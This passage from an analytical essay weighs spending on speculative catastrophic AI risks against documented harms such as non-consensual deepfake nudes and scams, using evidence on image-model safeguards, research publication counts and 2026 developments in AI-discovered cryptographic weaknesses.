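| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, its expected harm is ten times that of fake nudes. If the money would reduce that chance by only 0.1 percent, it would do twice as much good spent against fake nudes. If it would reduce the chance by 1 percent, it would do five times as much good spent against the disaster. For either reduction, the money does more good against the disaster if the chance is 1 in 100, and more good against fake nudes if the chance is 1 in 10,000.

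The weights matter too. Counting a death as 10,000 points would multiply every figure for the disaster by ten. Longtermists, who think that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, would also count the generations that extinction would prevent, so even a tiny probability of extinction could outweigh everything else. The strength of the arguments for catastrophe is therefore very important. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about those arguments make other causes, such as global health, relatively more attractive.

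Nobody has reliable figures for how much harm an extra dollar of safety spending prevents. Neglected problems often still have cheap remedies, and some of those for image abuse seem to require very little money. Apple removed 19 nudify apps after a journalist asked about them. But few papers have been published on biological risk or dangerous capabilities, so extra spending might prevent a lot of harm there too.

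Raza argues that researchers should shift towards the harms that are growing. Documented harm is good evidence about where to spend money, but it can't be the only evidence. It is a sensible guide when a harm recurs and next year will probably resemble this one, but a poor guide to a disaster that has never happened. It would only partly have worked for image models. The record before August 2022 pointed to sexual deepfakes as the main problem, but gave little idea of how much worse the problem would get. Anyone who waited for evidence from Stable Diffusion would have acted after its developer had given away the weights.

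### Giving credit for harm that didn't happen

Text models may have done less visible damage because their developers worked to prevent it. If so, a rule that moves money away from any harm with few victims would take money from the prevention work that succeeded. But a safety team that had achieved nothing could make the same argument. A low rate of misuse has three obvious explanations, and each predicts something different.

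| Explanation | Attempts at misuse | Skilled testers with the safeguards off | Open models of similar ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards worked | Many, mostly blocked | Succeed | Much misuse |
| Low demand | Few | Succeed | Little misuse |
| Low capability | Few or many | Fail | Little misuse |

For image models, most of this evidence exists. Casper and colleagues saw Reddit posts from people who had tried to make pornography with DALL-E 2, using prompts such as "transparent swimsuit", and had failed and often lost their accounts. These posts show that there was demand. They are anecdotes, but together with the record of Stable Diffusion, a comparable model without effective safeguards, they make a good case that OpenAI's safeguards prevented real harm.

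Stability AI's filtered model, Stable Diffusion 2.x, provides similar evidence. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three sexual terms and got 128 image results for it, compared with more than 179,000 for the unfiltered first generation. Part of that difference is because the filtered model was generally unpopular.

Nobody has assembled comparable evidence for text. Companies describe some of the users they ban but don't publish how many harmful requests their models refuse, or what happens to the people who made them. The trial in which chatbots gave novices no significant help with laboratory biology is consistent with the explanation that the models weren't capable enough, at least as of mid-2025. In Anthropic's case of the bird flu researcher, a filter blocked an attempt, but the researcher moved to weaker models, and there is no sign that the filter prevented an attack.

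A company could learn more by tightening a filter in some places before others and comparing attempts, evasions and later complaints. Such tests would work reasonably well for scams because they happen every day. The company could also give outside researchers its counts of blocked requests.

Incident records would be poor evidence of whether safeguards prevent catastrophes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a major attack has a 1 percent chance of happening each year without safeguards and a 0.5 percent chance with them. The chance of ten years without an attack is then about 90 percent without safeguards and 95 percent with them. Safeguards that halved the danger would barely change the record, so a decade without an attack can't show whether building them was worthwhile. Laboratory tests of what a model can do, and of how easily people can get round its filters, are better evidence.

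### Work under other names

Research on "AI safety" is only part of the effort against misuse. Technology companies usually assign sexual images, fraud and fake accounts to trust-and-safety teams, which enforce rules for users. OpenAI's filters for DALL-E 2 and its bans on scam centres are work of this kind. Researchers who count papers will miss most of it. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although every large AI company filters and moderates. Silva's 39 categories of safety and ethics research include none for sexual imagery or impersonation, so that count doesn't measure how much work was done on them.

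Researchers also studied fake media itself extensively. Raza collected 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025, of which 389 addressed a specific threat. Of these, 71 percent dealt with videos of public figures and 28.5 percent with audio. Only one paper dealt with intimate images that people make of classmates, colleagues or acquaintances. Raza's search terms found few papers from conferences on computer security and on how people use technology, where more work on such images probably appears, but the imbalance is far too large for that to explain all of it.

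By Raza's count, hundreds of researchers were working on fake faces and voices, so language models had not taken all the attention. The count instead supports the criticism that these researchers were mostly protecting politicians. Nearly all the audio papers tested detectors on recorded clips, but someone who gets a scam call needs a warning within seconds, over a poor phone line. Raza's evidence on harm is weaker than the count of papers. For example, Raza puts fraud losses involving synthetic media in the billions of dollars, while the FBI's first count of all AI-related losses came to $893 million.

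People can't always move from one problem to another, either. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of the two fields and finds that safety papers discuss adversarial attacks, reinforcement learning and the inner workings of models, while ethics papers discuss fairness, labour conditions and the environment. An interpretability researcher who joined a children's helpline would need to learn a new job. The law also limits research on sexual images, because nobody may collect a dataset of child abuse images and share it with other laboratories. Qiwei and colleagues warn that the work is not suitable for every researcher, and want those who do it to work with experts on sexual violence.

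Some skills do transfer. *Bridging the Gap* lists unlearning among the methods found only in safety papers, and researchers are already testing whether it can remove an image model's ability to make sexual pictures. Stephen Casper co-wrote both the 2022 post about DALL-E 2 and the 2025 study of video models by Kamachee and colleagues. But Qiwei and colleagues point out that standard techniques such as filters and concept erasure depend on a cooperative operator. An expert in making chatbots refuse requests may therefore have little to offer against a nudify service.

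Money is easier to redirect than staff, since a funder can support a hotline without retraining anyone. But a company that cancelled its tests for biological risks would not necessarily give the savings to a hotline, and might release its next model sooner instead.

### The case for looking ahead in 2026

In January 2026 Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, told Booth that he expected many more cyberattacks with significant financial losses very soon. Within months, criminals were using AI agents to do nearly all the work in some large data thefts, though we don't know how much money they made. The researchers who prepared for such attacks before they became common were right to do so.

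A stronger example came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and said that the public faced no immediate threat. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. By the definitions used here, this is a hazard, not a documented harm. If defenders waited for victims before acting, they might have to replace the affected cryptography while attackers were already exploiting it.

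These advances are a strong reason to test the most capable models, especially for cyberattacks. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model would help a terrorist make a virus, which also takes laboratory skill and materials. They also can't show that companies divided their effort well in 2023, and they don't make image abuse less common or harder to prevent.

People can know about a harm for years and still design their defences for a different one. The image record supports this complaint, which is narrower than the original argument. Qiwei and colleagues examined 39 highly cited papers on defences against synthetic media. Of these, 34 never mentioned non-consensual intimate images, five mentioned them in passing, and none contained a defence designed for them. The search made this result more likely because it required words such as "detection" or "watermark", which describe ways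 to tell real images from fake ones. But these are influential papers, and the abuse was already well known when they were written.

Legal scholars noticed the same tendency. Wang (2023), in *Don't Believe Your Eyes*, notes that much of the legal writing on deepfakes was about fake news, and quotes a scholar who thought people "over-focus on the theoretical possibility of deepfake-induced geopolitical instability".

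Raza suggests how this neglect sustains itself. Of 13 widely used benchmarks for detecting deepfakes, ten concern public figures and none concerns intimate images of private people. A student who uses a standard benchmark can compare results with earlier papers and publish quickly, while one who studies fake nudes must first justify a new test and find lawful data. Legal limits and embarrassment might have kept researchers away even if every threat model had included the problem. Qiwei and colleagues reply that algorithmic fairness was also a fringe topic a decade ago, until a few influential papers and new conferences established it.

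Officially listing a harm may not be enough to prevent it either. Britain's Online Safety Act already required platforms such as X to assess the risk of illegal intimate images and to take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing them. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), published during the Grok episode, concluded that X appeared not to have met these duties. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January, two weeks after X introduced the feature.
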